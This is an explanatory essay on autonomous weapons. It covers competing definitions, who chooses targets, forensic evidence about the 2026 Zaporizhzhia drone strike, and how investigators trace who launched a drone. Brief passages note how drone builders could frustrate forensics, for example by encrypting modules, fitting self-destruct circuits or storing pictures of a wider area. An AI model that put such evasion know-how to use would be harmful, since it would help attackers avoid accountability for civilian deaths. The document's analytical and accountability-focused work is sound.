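# Autonomous weapons and the difficulty of knowing who sent them, what was intended and who was in control

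## What an autonomous weapon is and who has a hand in its actions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. A person arms or launches it, and its sensors and software then determine which object it hits and when. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Landmines fit the description, and so do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Small drones that carry a camera, a warhead and image-recognition software can now attack in the same way on roads and in towns.

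Whoever judges such a strike has to find out who sent the weapon, what the senders meant it to do and who was in control of it. A strike at Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, raised all of these questions in July 2026. Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade but still disagree about what the rules would cover. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave the governments' experts two more years to work on them, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

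### Two definitions and their gaps

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it attacks when readings from its sensors (heat, light, shape, speed, radio signals) fit a "target profile", a generalized description, often learned from images, of the kind of object to attack. The weapon need not use AI. Mines count, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Software does not make a weapon autonomous if it only navigates or "locks on" to a target that people defined beforehand. Programs that help officers choose targets also fall outside the definition.

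The ICRC does not specify how general a profile has to be. "Tracked vehicles" is plainly a general profile, while a stored photograph of one particular bridge is plainly a pre-defined target. A profile so detailed that only one object in the district could fit it falls between the two, and the definition gives no way to classify it. The ICRC also leaves accountability outside the scope of its paper, so finding that a weapon was autonomous is not enough to determine who must answer for it.

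The main rival definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been dropped, but also that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update to the directive.

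The directive contrasts these weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the directive does not settle whether an operator has selected those tanks.

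The Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people *intend* them to do, so one drone can fit both descriptions. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack alone, yet according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. An examiner who took such a drone apart would find that it could attack alone, but the rule against letting it do so might exist only in the settings and the crew's orders. Some homing missiles raise the same problem. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous because the procedures for using them make it likely that only the selected target is in front of the seeker when it switches on.

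In its provisional *Rolling Text* (2025), a United Nations expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, characterises lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies under the draft if a person set the parameters of the target, so one programmed to attack only tanks would be included.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that definitions of this kind are far too broad to guide more than the most basic rules, since they cover weapons from landmines to missile interceptors. They also object to the word "can" because, read strictly, it excludes a weapon that has broken down, which is exactly the kind a regulator would worry about. They propose adding "if properly functioning" and then specifying, for each system, which functions are autonomous and to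 what degree. Narrower definitions also have drawbacks. Britain's defence ministry once counted a system as autonomous only if it understood "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so high that the ministry could truthfully deny owning any autonomous weapons.

### Who chooses the target, and when

Much writing on the subject sorts weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but the meanings of these phrases vary. Just Security uses "on the loop" for supervised autonomous weapons, while *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses it for semi-autonomous weapons, such as a self-aiming rifle whose owner picks the target. It is safer to ask who chooses the specific target, such as a particular truck, and when.

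Under remote control, a person chooses the target at the time of the attack. The operator steers or stops the weapon through a control link, which is a radio, satellite or cable connection. The operator watches a picture that arrives over the same link and can usually change the weapon's course until shortly before impact.

With last-mile autonomy, a person designates the target and software steers the weapon through the final part of the attack. Seconds or minutes may pass between the person's choice and the explosion, and the link may fail in that time. According to Just Security, an operator flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the way, and the munition's guidance could pursue the selected target even after the connection dropped. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their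 screens, although the drones could also adjust their flight and rank targets after losing the signal. If the guidance slips from the tank an operator chose to the bus beside it, the weapon hits a target that nobody selected.

A weapon sent to search an area is different because no person chooses the particular target. People choose a type of object and a place, and the software picks the object when it finds a match. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters, has worked roughly this way since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a more recent Russian loitering munition, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Evidence that weapons have actually been used in this mode is often thin. According to a 2021 UN report, forces in Libya used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data connection against convoys and retreating fighters.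 Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes that.

Supervising a weapon does not move it from one of these groups to another. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a zone. A commander can switch it off, but the gun still selects its targets while it is on. How useful this veto is depends on how much time and information the commander has. This affects human control, meaning people's ability to foresee, limit and stop what a weapon does. People dispute how much human control is enough.

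### One attack from training images to strike

Armed forces divide an attack into a "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood point out that software can take over any one of these steps without the others. For a weapon that searches an area, though, the chain omits much of what happens before the attack. Suppose a unit wants to destroy two enemy radars mounted on trucks and has a loitering munition with a camera.

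Months or years earlier, engineers at the developer gathered thousands of pictures of radar trucks and other vehicles, labelled them, and adjusted the software until its labels agreed with theirs. Some pictures may have come from a supplier. Other suppliers sold the camera and the processor, perhaps without knowing they would be used in a weapon. The engineers can measure how often the software errs on pictures they kept back for testing. They cannot know how it will handle mud, snow or camouflage netting missing from their pictures unless someone keeps checking it once the weapon is in service, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from an Arizona public radio station, covers a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Six of the ten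 had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but one would expect these officials to know whether such monitoring was planned.

The trained software then becomes part of a target profile. Someone decides which classes of object the weapon may attack and how close the match must be before it does. Loosening this threshold makes the weapon miss fewer radars but attack more trucks by mistake. Whoever sets it accepts that risk on behalf of everyone who drives a truck in the area. The developer may fix the threshold at the factory or leave it to officers in the field.

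Next, a commander sets the mission area and the hours of the search. This decision can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose the software recognises a real radar truck nine times in ten and mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a radar. In a district with the two radars and 3,000 civilian trucks, a complete search would produce on average 1.8 correct matches and 3 false ones. The weapon dives at the first match it makes, so it is more likely to hit a civilian truck than a radar. If the same weapon searches a closed military zone with 30 civilian trucks, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.03. The engineers know the error rate and the commander's staff know the traffic, so someone has to combine the two to know the risk.

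The ICRC finds that armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons, other than mines, only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. It also finds that most of these weapons operate where civilians are absent or kept out, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It warns that newer weapons, including loitering munitions, are expanding the range of targets and the places where autonomous weapons are used.

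The crew loads the mission file, arms the munition and launches it. They know the time and place, their unit and the order they received, but may know very little about the pictures behind the profile. The ICRC insists that humans always make the decision to launch and carry out the attack, even when people speak of machines that "decide". Yet the people who launch the weapon lack knowledge that a person firing a rifle normally has. They cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

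During the search, the situation on the ground may change from what the commander expected. Trucks may arrive, the light may fade, or the enemy may put out decoys or jam the control link. The Department of Defense lists jamming, false signals, decoys, coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of weapon failure. The crew may see some of this and call the weapon back if the link still works, but without it nobody on the launching side can know what is in front of the camera.

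The software then compares an image of a truck with the profile and, when the score passes the threshold, selects that truck as the target. A pilot or gunner used to perform this step. If the weapon has no working link, nobody is aware of the selection as it happens. The munition hits the truck moments later. The crew may learn the result from another drone or a news report, or may never learn it. If the truck was a baker's van, the strike was what the Department of Defense calls an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets.

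### Why a pilot usually keeps the answers together

If a piloted aircraft bombs the same radars, evidence about who sent it, what was intended or who was in control tends to lead to evidence about the other two. The pilot's unit points to the sender. The pilot's orders, and what the pilot saw through the windscreen or on a display, help show the purpose. The pilot also released the bomb, which bears on who was in control. A single recording in which the pilot reports a radar truck, asks permission to fire and receives it would largely answer all three questions. A remote drone operator is harder to find than a captured pilot, but the same reasoning applies once the operator is found.

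This usually works, but not always. Pilots sometimes mistake what they see, disobey orders or lie afterwards, and governments sometimes deny that an aircraft was theirs. Even then, a person chose the target and fired at it, and we can ask what that person knew.

After an area search there may be no such person, and an investigator can fully answer one of the three questions (who sent the weapon, what was intended and who was in control) while having no evidence on the other two. A serial number on a fragment may lead to the developer and perhaps to the buyer. That helps with tracing, which means establishing as fact who built, launched and ordered the weapon, but it reveals little about the intended target. The mission file would show the purpose in general terms, such as radar trucks in this district before dawn, but not why the munition dived at a van. A log of the match might explain that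 without identifying the launch crew.

### Acting, intending and answering for it

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely cause or undergo events. A burglar who breaks a window acts, whereas a falling branch that breaks one only causes damage. Theories differ on what agency requires, and calling a weapon "autonomous" does not settle whether it has agency. Lundgren and Wood explain that engineers call a system autonomous if it carries out tasks without direct supervision, while in philosophy and law the word suggests a free agent who makes genuine choices. A munition that searches a district is autonomous in the engineers' sense.

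Intention is what an agent is trying to bring about by acting, and it can be general or particular. The commander in the example intended to destroy radar trucks in a certain district, but had no intention regarding the van, which no one involved knew existed. A pilot who bombs the van by mistake does intend to hit that particular vehicle, but is wrong about what it is.

Responsibility, in the sense of having to answer for harm, takes several forms that people often confuse. A state is legally responsible when its conduct breaches its international obligations. Legal attribution determines which conduct counts as the state's own, and the standard case is the acts of its soldiers on duty. A responsible state must end the breach and make reparation, and a claimant does not generally have to show that any individual committed a crime.

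Criminal guilt belongs to a person. A prosecutor has to prove what the accused did and the mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness the crime requires. Recklessness means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk of harm. A munition has no state of mind that could meet this requirement, as *Warfare* notes, so a court has to look at the people involved and what each of them knew.

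Moral blame and legal responsibility can fall on different people. An engineer who knew that the training pictures contained no delivery vans, and kept quiet to meet a deadline, may deserve blame for the baker's death without having committed a crime. If the commander asked every sensible question and received false assurances, he or she may deserve no blame. The state may still owe the baker's family compensation if the army's testing fell short of what the law requires.

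## Establishing what the machine decided for itself

On the morning of 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas, which are small, cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drones built largely of plywood, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. None was transmitting radio signals. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front and had no control link to them afterwards. As one drone came in, its software chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed them and blew up against the wall of a nearby block of flats, close to where people were taking shelter. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

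Local sources confirm that people died in the attack. OBOZ.UA's *У нее було много планов* carries the university's notice of Bubynets's death, and IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* shows the official toll rising during the day from three injured to ten injured and one dead. That evening, investigators opened a criminal case for violating the laws of war and intentional murder. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that Ivan Fedorov, who heads the regional administration, said a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. His statement does not quite match the account of a drone hitting the wall of a nearby building. Several stations were attacked that day, so he may have meant another drone, or he may have spoken imprecisely in the first hours.

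A drone heading for a petrol station does not show that software chose the target, because someone had evidently decided that petrol stations were worth hitting. The Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, counted 66 Russian attacks on Ukrainian petrol stations in June, up from 15 in May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, warned that Russian forces were using large numbers of an autonomous version of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). His warning makes the claim about 6 July more plausible but does not prove it for any particular drone. Russia has not publicly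 acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so the claim rests on what Ukrainian examiners found.

### What each find shows

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the Times investigation's finding that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. A standard Molniya needs a radio link, so the missing antenna rules out a pilot who steers by radio. It does not show that software picked the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna could also fly a route that its crew programmed before launch.

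A pilot could also steer such a drone through a glass fibre that unwinds behind it. ISW, an American research group that follows the war, reported in September 2025 that Russian forces were finishing tests of Molniyas on fibre-optic cable, with a range of up to 20 kilometres. The petrol station was within that range if the crew launched from no more than about 6 kilometres behind the front. Beskrestnov noted that the cable reduces the size of the warhead, so it should be bulky enough for examiners to notice in an unexploded drone, though they could miss it among fragments.

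Meduza reports that the fatal drone was one of the group of about six that transmitted nothing, so the radio silence is evidence about that drone itself. An operator who steers by video needs the drone to send pictures, so silence throughout the flight argues against any live radio feed, including one relayed through another drone. Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) mentions that Russian crews have begun steering some Molniyas this way, through longer-range Gerbera drones. However, a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable or flying a fixed route would be just as silent. The finding also depends on the receivers used, and Meduza does not specify who was listening, on which frequencies or for how long.

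Inside the drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells from $249. Times reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made them, according to The Insider, so the finding does not rest on Ukrainian officials' word alone. A drone with this computer has enough processing power to recognise objects in video as it flies. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called it the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. She may be right, but investigators cannot tell from a processor who chose a particular target.

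Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted, so their experts could open its files, which included images of terrain. In Новини.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*, Beskrestnov said that such drones navigate by comparing the camera's view with the ground, using landmarks by day and the lighting along main roads at night. The images explain how a drone without satellite navigation could reach the city. They do not show that it chose a target, since a drone can follow a map to a fixed point and dive there without choosing one, and the ICRC does not count navigation software as autonomy in the relevant sense. The images could help establish where the drone was able to navigate, because they cover only certain ground.

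The most important find was the code. The experts said it showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack, and Rzeczpospolita reports that these included propane tanks. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these drones usually run YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition network. Such a network draws boxes around objects in a video frame and gives each box a class name ("truck", "tank") and a score. An examiner can learn what it could recognise from its list of classes. Separate instructions determine what the program does with the boxes, such as displaying them on an operator's screen or steering the drone into the highest-scoring object. An examiner has to find the steering instructions and check that they do not wait for a person's approval. If the drone also had no radio or fibre, no approval could have reached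 it in flight, so the missing antenna and the code are much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

An examiner with the complete code could work out what a drone would do in given conditions, but would also want a log of its last seconds to establish what it did on a particular morning. The log would include the boxes the software drew around objects, the scores it gave them and the object it selected. Meduza's list includes no such log, which may be why Hindustan Times and Rzeczpospolita qualify their accounts of the propane tanks with "most likely" and "probably" respectively. The software could have locked on to a fuel pump or a car. The drone could also have hit the building before the software had selected anything, in which case a navigation failure killed the three people. However, Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone had begun to descend sharply towards the station, which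 suggests that an attack run was under way.

There is also some doubt about which drone the files came from. Meduza writes that the experts examined wreckage of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas, and that the readable module was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia". But the two drones officials showed to reporters had failed to explode, and Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier attacks. The Insider also places the minicomputers in the wreckage of other drones. If the code came from one of those, the conclusion about the fatal drone was inferred from its similarity to them. That is reasonable, since the drones were of one type and Russian forces used them against one city within weeks of each other, but the inference would fail if the crew had loaded different software onto the fatal drone.

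CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reasons in much the same way about a similar drone, the V2U, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded it as a fully autonomous weapon. It bases this on the drones' missing communication parts, their onboard computing and their behaviour in combat, including flights in which they appeared to select targets independently and coordinate by visual markings. "Likely" also seems the right word for Zaporizhzhia. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar's judgement was that, if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The Insider and Hindustan Times report that judgement without the condition.

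The behaviour of drones in Zaporizhzhia may yet provide evidence of whether software is finding their targets. Residents have started to put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software, according to Rzeczpospolita. The sheets would be less likely to fool an experienced pilot watching video, and would not affect a drone flying a fixed route. If drones missed the sheeted tanks more often than uncovered ones, that would be some evidence that software was being used to find them.

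### The same aircraft with a person choosing

Last-mile autonomy needs nearly all of the same equipment. When Ukraine's defence ministry tested such systems in September 2026, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, according to Hindustan Times. The pilot had still chosen the vehicle. Russian Molniyas can do this too, according to Beskrestnov's account of intercepted footage, which Kohanets relays in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*.

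Odessa Journal lists a camera, an "AI module" and a radio modem as the usual fittings of a Molniya drone. An examiner who finds a camera and a computer in a burnt airframe therefore needs to know whether it also carried a modem. In an intact drone, the mounting, wiring and antenna socket may show this, but an explosion can scatter them all. The software may also look similar whether or not a pilot chose the target, because the same recognition network can help a pilot lock on to a vehicle or select one without a pilot. The difference lies in the instructions that link a recognised object to the steering, which an examiner can read only if the memory survives and is accessible.

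If the Russian engineers had encrypted the module, the Ukrainian experts would have lost the terrain images, the list of classes and the instructions for attack. They could still have argued from the airframe, the camera, the Jetson and the lack of an antenna that nobody steered the drone by radio, but they could not have told whether it searched for propane tanks or dived at a fixed point. The engineers had taken at least one precaution against examination. An AI Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia within days of the strike carried a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened the top cover, as Beskrestnov noted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Later versions may well be encrypted, and an investigator who cannot open a module should not take that as evidence that the drone chose its own target or that it did not.

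### Whether operators chose the tanks or only the area

The published accounts disagree about how much the operators specified. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Hindustan Times writes that they sent it to an area without designating a target and left it to find something that matched a category. Meduza and The Insider write that the operators aimed the drone at a particular station and software picked the final target there. All four rely on the same Times investigation, so the disagreement probably comes from paraphrase, not separate evidence.

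They may even be describing the same facts. If the crew entered the station's position and loaded a network that could recognise only propane tanks, it would be fair to say both that they had programmed the drone to destroy the tanks there and that the software had found the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's own article adds that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

The difference still matters for classifying the weapon. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only a specific target group that an operator has selected. The crew arguably selected such a group if they studied a photograph of the station, saw one row of tanks and sent the drone to attack them, but they did not if they sent it to attack whatever it recognised in the neighbourhood. The UN experts' draft would treat the drone as autonomous in both cases, as long as the software identified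 and selected the tanks.

Who should answer for the three deaths also depends partly on what the crew specified. If they specified the tanks, someone chose to blow up containers of gas close to an apartment building and could have looked at the building first. If they specified only an area, they accepted a risk to anyone near any object the software might match, without knowing where that object would be.

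The drone's files could settle most of this. An examiner would look for the destination (a single point or an area), the object classes enabled for that flight, and what the drone was instructed to do if nothing matched. Rzeczpospolita reports that local services in Zaporizhzhia told the Times the autonomous drones had targeted petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks. If the fatal drone's file listed several of these, the software was choosing between kinds of object as well as between individual ones.

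Beskrestnov's general descriptions fit either account. In Lenta.ru's report, crews load the parameters of the buildings or vehicles they want to hit. In Главком's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі*, he describes a drone that could follow a road and search whatever passes in front of its camera for lorries and fuel tankers. The same type of drone can apparently be sent out either way, so knowing the type will not show what this crew did.

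### The earlier claims about Libya and Bakhmut

Before Zaporizhzhia, observers thought that a machine had selected its own victims in Libya. The claim, about the Turkish Kargu-2, comes from the report that accompanied the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator.

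These sentences support much weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked, and "remotely engaged" would fit an ordinary piloted drone. The remark about connectivity describes how someone had programmed the weapon, and a weapon that does not require a link may still have one. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) accordingly speaks of a "possible use". Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone died. The passage cites no wreckage, code or flight records that could show what the software did.

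After the UN report drew attention, STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet The Independent reported that STM itself described the drone as using machine learning to classify objects and "select and engage targets". Each statement could be true of some version or setting of the drone, but neither shows how fighters in Libya used it.

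The claim about Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, has the opposite weakness. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing press reports from 2026, describes a Ukrainian test about two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. He is from the side that launched the drones, so the sender is not in question. His account of a particular event in which software chose the targets is better evidence on this point than the UN panel had.

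But he makes drones, so he has a commercial reason to say that they work. His remark also describes the result more clearly than the method. Ten drones that dived at ten fixed points in a field could have killed two people without recognising anything. A video from the drones or a log of their matches would show whether they recognised their targets, and the people who ran the test could have kept both.

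The evidence from Zaporizhzhia includes photographs of the hardware and a reported reading of the code, but no statement from the people who launched the drone. The physical evidence makes the case stronger than the one in Libya. Whether it is also stronger than the one in Bakhmut depends on how much one trusts a manufacturer who admits to a killing, compared with officials who describe an enemy's weapon.

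### Common errors

Manufacturers' claims can mislead in both directions, since a company may call a weapon autonomous to sell it and deny that it is autonomous when the publicity turns bad. Labels are no more reliable. StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) lists "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence" among the parts of one Molniya. A tracker keeps the camera or the aircraft pointed at an object that someone or something else has already picked, so the word "AI" on a component is no evidence that the component chose the object.

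Investigators can just as easily read too much into hardware. Gizmodo wrote that Ukrainian officials worked out the drone's "fully autonomous nature" when they found an Nvidia computer in the debris, but the computer alone could not have shown that. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* quotes an analyst as saying that an Nvidia Jetson Orin in that larger drone served for terminal targeting, like the seeker head of a missile. A seeker can home in on a target that a person picked. A modest processor does not rule out autonomy either, since Israel's Harpy searched for radars by itself decades before such boards existed.

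A drone that lost its radio link in flight can also look like one that never had a link. Both armies jam radio so heavily that many radio-controlled drones lose their signal before they reach their targets, and last-mile guidance exists largely to deal with that. If a drone stops transmitting ten seconds before impact, its pilot may have chosen the target a second earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz overlooks this possibility in arguing that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch matters for liability. Recordings from earlier in the flight would show whether the drone had been transmitting, and so whether there was a pilot to look for.

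## Tracing who sent the weapon

At Zaporizhzhia, examiners could be fairly sure which army had launched the drone before they opened its computer, because the Molniya is a Russian model and the front was close by. It would be much harder to identify the unit that launched it or the officer who approved the target. Away from a front line, an investigator may not even know which country to suspect.

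### From an explosion to a sender

Tracing usually takes six steps, and a failure at any of them can leave the later ones without evidence. Investigators first use damage, radar records, video or witnesses who stood in different places to confirm that there was a weapon. They then recover its parts, photograph each one where it fell and record everyone who handles it, so that nobody can plausibly claim later that a piece was swapped. They use the parts to trace manufacturers and buyers. Then they reconstruct the weapon's route, look for the launch site, and try to connect the site to a unit and the unit to a state.

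A serial number leads to the manufacturer, then to a distributor, and then to the distributor's customer. If the part is a missile seeker with three customers in the world, the manufacturer's records may be enough. Mass-market parts are much harder to trace. Nvidia could confirm that it had made the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, but almost anyone can buy one, and the buyer may have resold it. *Physical Manifestations of Ambiguity* (Dyson, 2025), a doctoral thesis on drones and deniability, argues that the spread of drones and the ease of modifying them make it harder to tell who operates one and for what purpose. A hobby drone with a warhead taped to it could belong to an army, a criminal gang or a lone attacker.

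Investigators may learn more from how the builder put the weapon together, such as the wiring, the shape of the airframe or the choice of explosive. The Kyiv Independent's *US intel links explosive drone found at German airport to Russia's military* (2026) reports that unnamed US intelligence officials used this kind of evidence to assess an armed drone found at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany in August 2026. They considered its structure and explosives "typical" of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know which drones the officials compared this one with, and how often drones from other workshops share those features.

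The later steps are generally less certain than the early ones, and investigations of computer attacks show a similar pattern. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) summarises work by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who separate the questions of how an attack worked, what it amounted to, and who ordered it and why. None of these has a certain answer, and the uncertainty grows as the investigator moves from the technique to the people behind it.

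An autonomous weapon leaves investigators less evidence of who sent it. A remotely piloted drone has a pilot, whom police may find, and a control signal that leads towards the pilot. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026) explains that small drones have traditionally needed a direct line-of-sight radio link, though both sides in Ukraine now extend it by relaying the signal through other drones. Without a relay, the pilot has to be fairly close. A weapon that finds its own target needs no pilot or control signal, so the crew can launch it and drive away, or leave it in a crate with a timer and be in another country when it takes off.

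Autonomy can also add evidence. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures has to carry pictures of its route. If they begin at a particular wood or farm track, investigators know where to start looking for the launch site. A careful crew could prevent this by encrypting the memory or loading pictures of a much larger area than the drone needs.

### What the range of a drone can show

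Suppose a small petrol-engined drone hits a fuel depot and nobody claims the attack. Engineers measure the tank, test a similar engine and conclude that the drone could have flown for up to two hours at 100 km/h, so its crew launched it from somewhere within 200 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 125,700 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. If the drone could fly 220 kilometres, only 10 per cent further, the area would grow by 21 per cent. A steady wind of 30 km/h would move the whole circle 60 kilometres upwind without changing its area.

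Security camera footage then shows the drone arriving from the east and narrows its direction to a 20-degree sector. If the drone flew straight, the crew launched it from somewhere in that sector, which covers 20/360 of the circle, or about 7,000 square kilometres. That is still a large area, but police could start checking rental cars and the cameras on the main roads.

But the crew could have programmed turns. The camera shows only the last few seconds, so the drone may have come from the west, gone around the town and attacked from the far side. The search area is then close to 125,700 square kilometres again. If radar shows that the drone flew the last 50 kilometres in a straight line, it could have flown up to 150 kilometres before that. The launch site may be anywhere within that distance of the point where the radar track begins, which is still an area of about 70,700 square kilometres.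 To get back to roughly 7,000 square kilometres without assuming a straight course, investigators would need to have picked up the drone about 150 kilometres from the depot.

A control signal could have made most of this unnecessary, because two receiving stations can locate a transmitter by each measuring its direction and finding where the two lines cross. Suppose each station is 50 kilometres from the operator and measures direction to within 2 degrees either way. Each line is then a strip about 3.5 kilometres wide at the operator's position, and if the strips cross at right angles, they overlap in an area of about 12 square kilometres. However, the stations must have been listening during the flight, and if the operator used a relay drone, they may find only the relay.

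A weapon's range is more useful for testing a claim of responsibility than for finding a launch site, because the claim suggests a launch area to check the range against. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in eastern Saudi Arabia. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of north-western Yemen, said they had sent ten drones. The wreckage that Saudi officials displayed four days later included parts of cruise missiles, which did not fit that account. American officials, who put the drones' maximum range at about 900 kilometres, later said that one had passed over a point some 200 kilometres north-west of the target. On those figures it could have flown at most 700 kilometres to get there, and Houthi territory was more than 1,000 kilometres away. In January 2020 a UN panel of experts on Yemen also concluded that the Houthis were unlikely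 to have launched the attack, given the weapons' range and their approach from the north.

The calculation ruled out one sender but did not show who the sender was. The area within 700 kilometres of that point includes parts of Iran, Iraq and Kuwait and much of Saudi Arabia. The US and Saudi governments blamed Iran, largely because of the weapons' design, and Iran denied involvement. A weapon's design is evidence of who built it, but Iran has supplied weapons to others, including the Houthis. No one has shown that the drones at Abqaiq chose their own targets. They probably flew to programmed points, so investigators had no pilot's signal to trace there either.

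### Confirming that there was a drone

Danish police had no wreckage to examine when they investigated the objects that shut down Copenhagen Airport on 22 September 2025. In June 2026, Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen said they could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity around the airport, according to Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). Without a confirmed drone, the police could not calculate a range or trace components, and they closed the case without identifying any suspects.

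A week earlier, the Danish armed forces had concluded more firmly, from soldiers' observations and technical information, that drones had flown over their own installations several times that September. Both findings may be right, since they concern different places. Drones over military bases make a drone over the airport somewhat more plausible, but they are not evidence of what the airport's staff saw.

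Denmark's justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, remarked that in hybrid warfare (sabotage, spying and disruption short of open war) "the adversary does not reveal itself", so some questions may never be answered. That is true of a real covert operation, but Wammen assumed there was an adversary at Copenhagen, which the police had just said they could not show. If investigators treat a lack of traces as typical of a skilled enemy, no search result could count against the theory that there was one.

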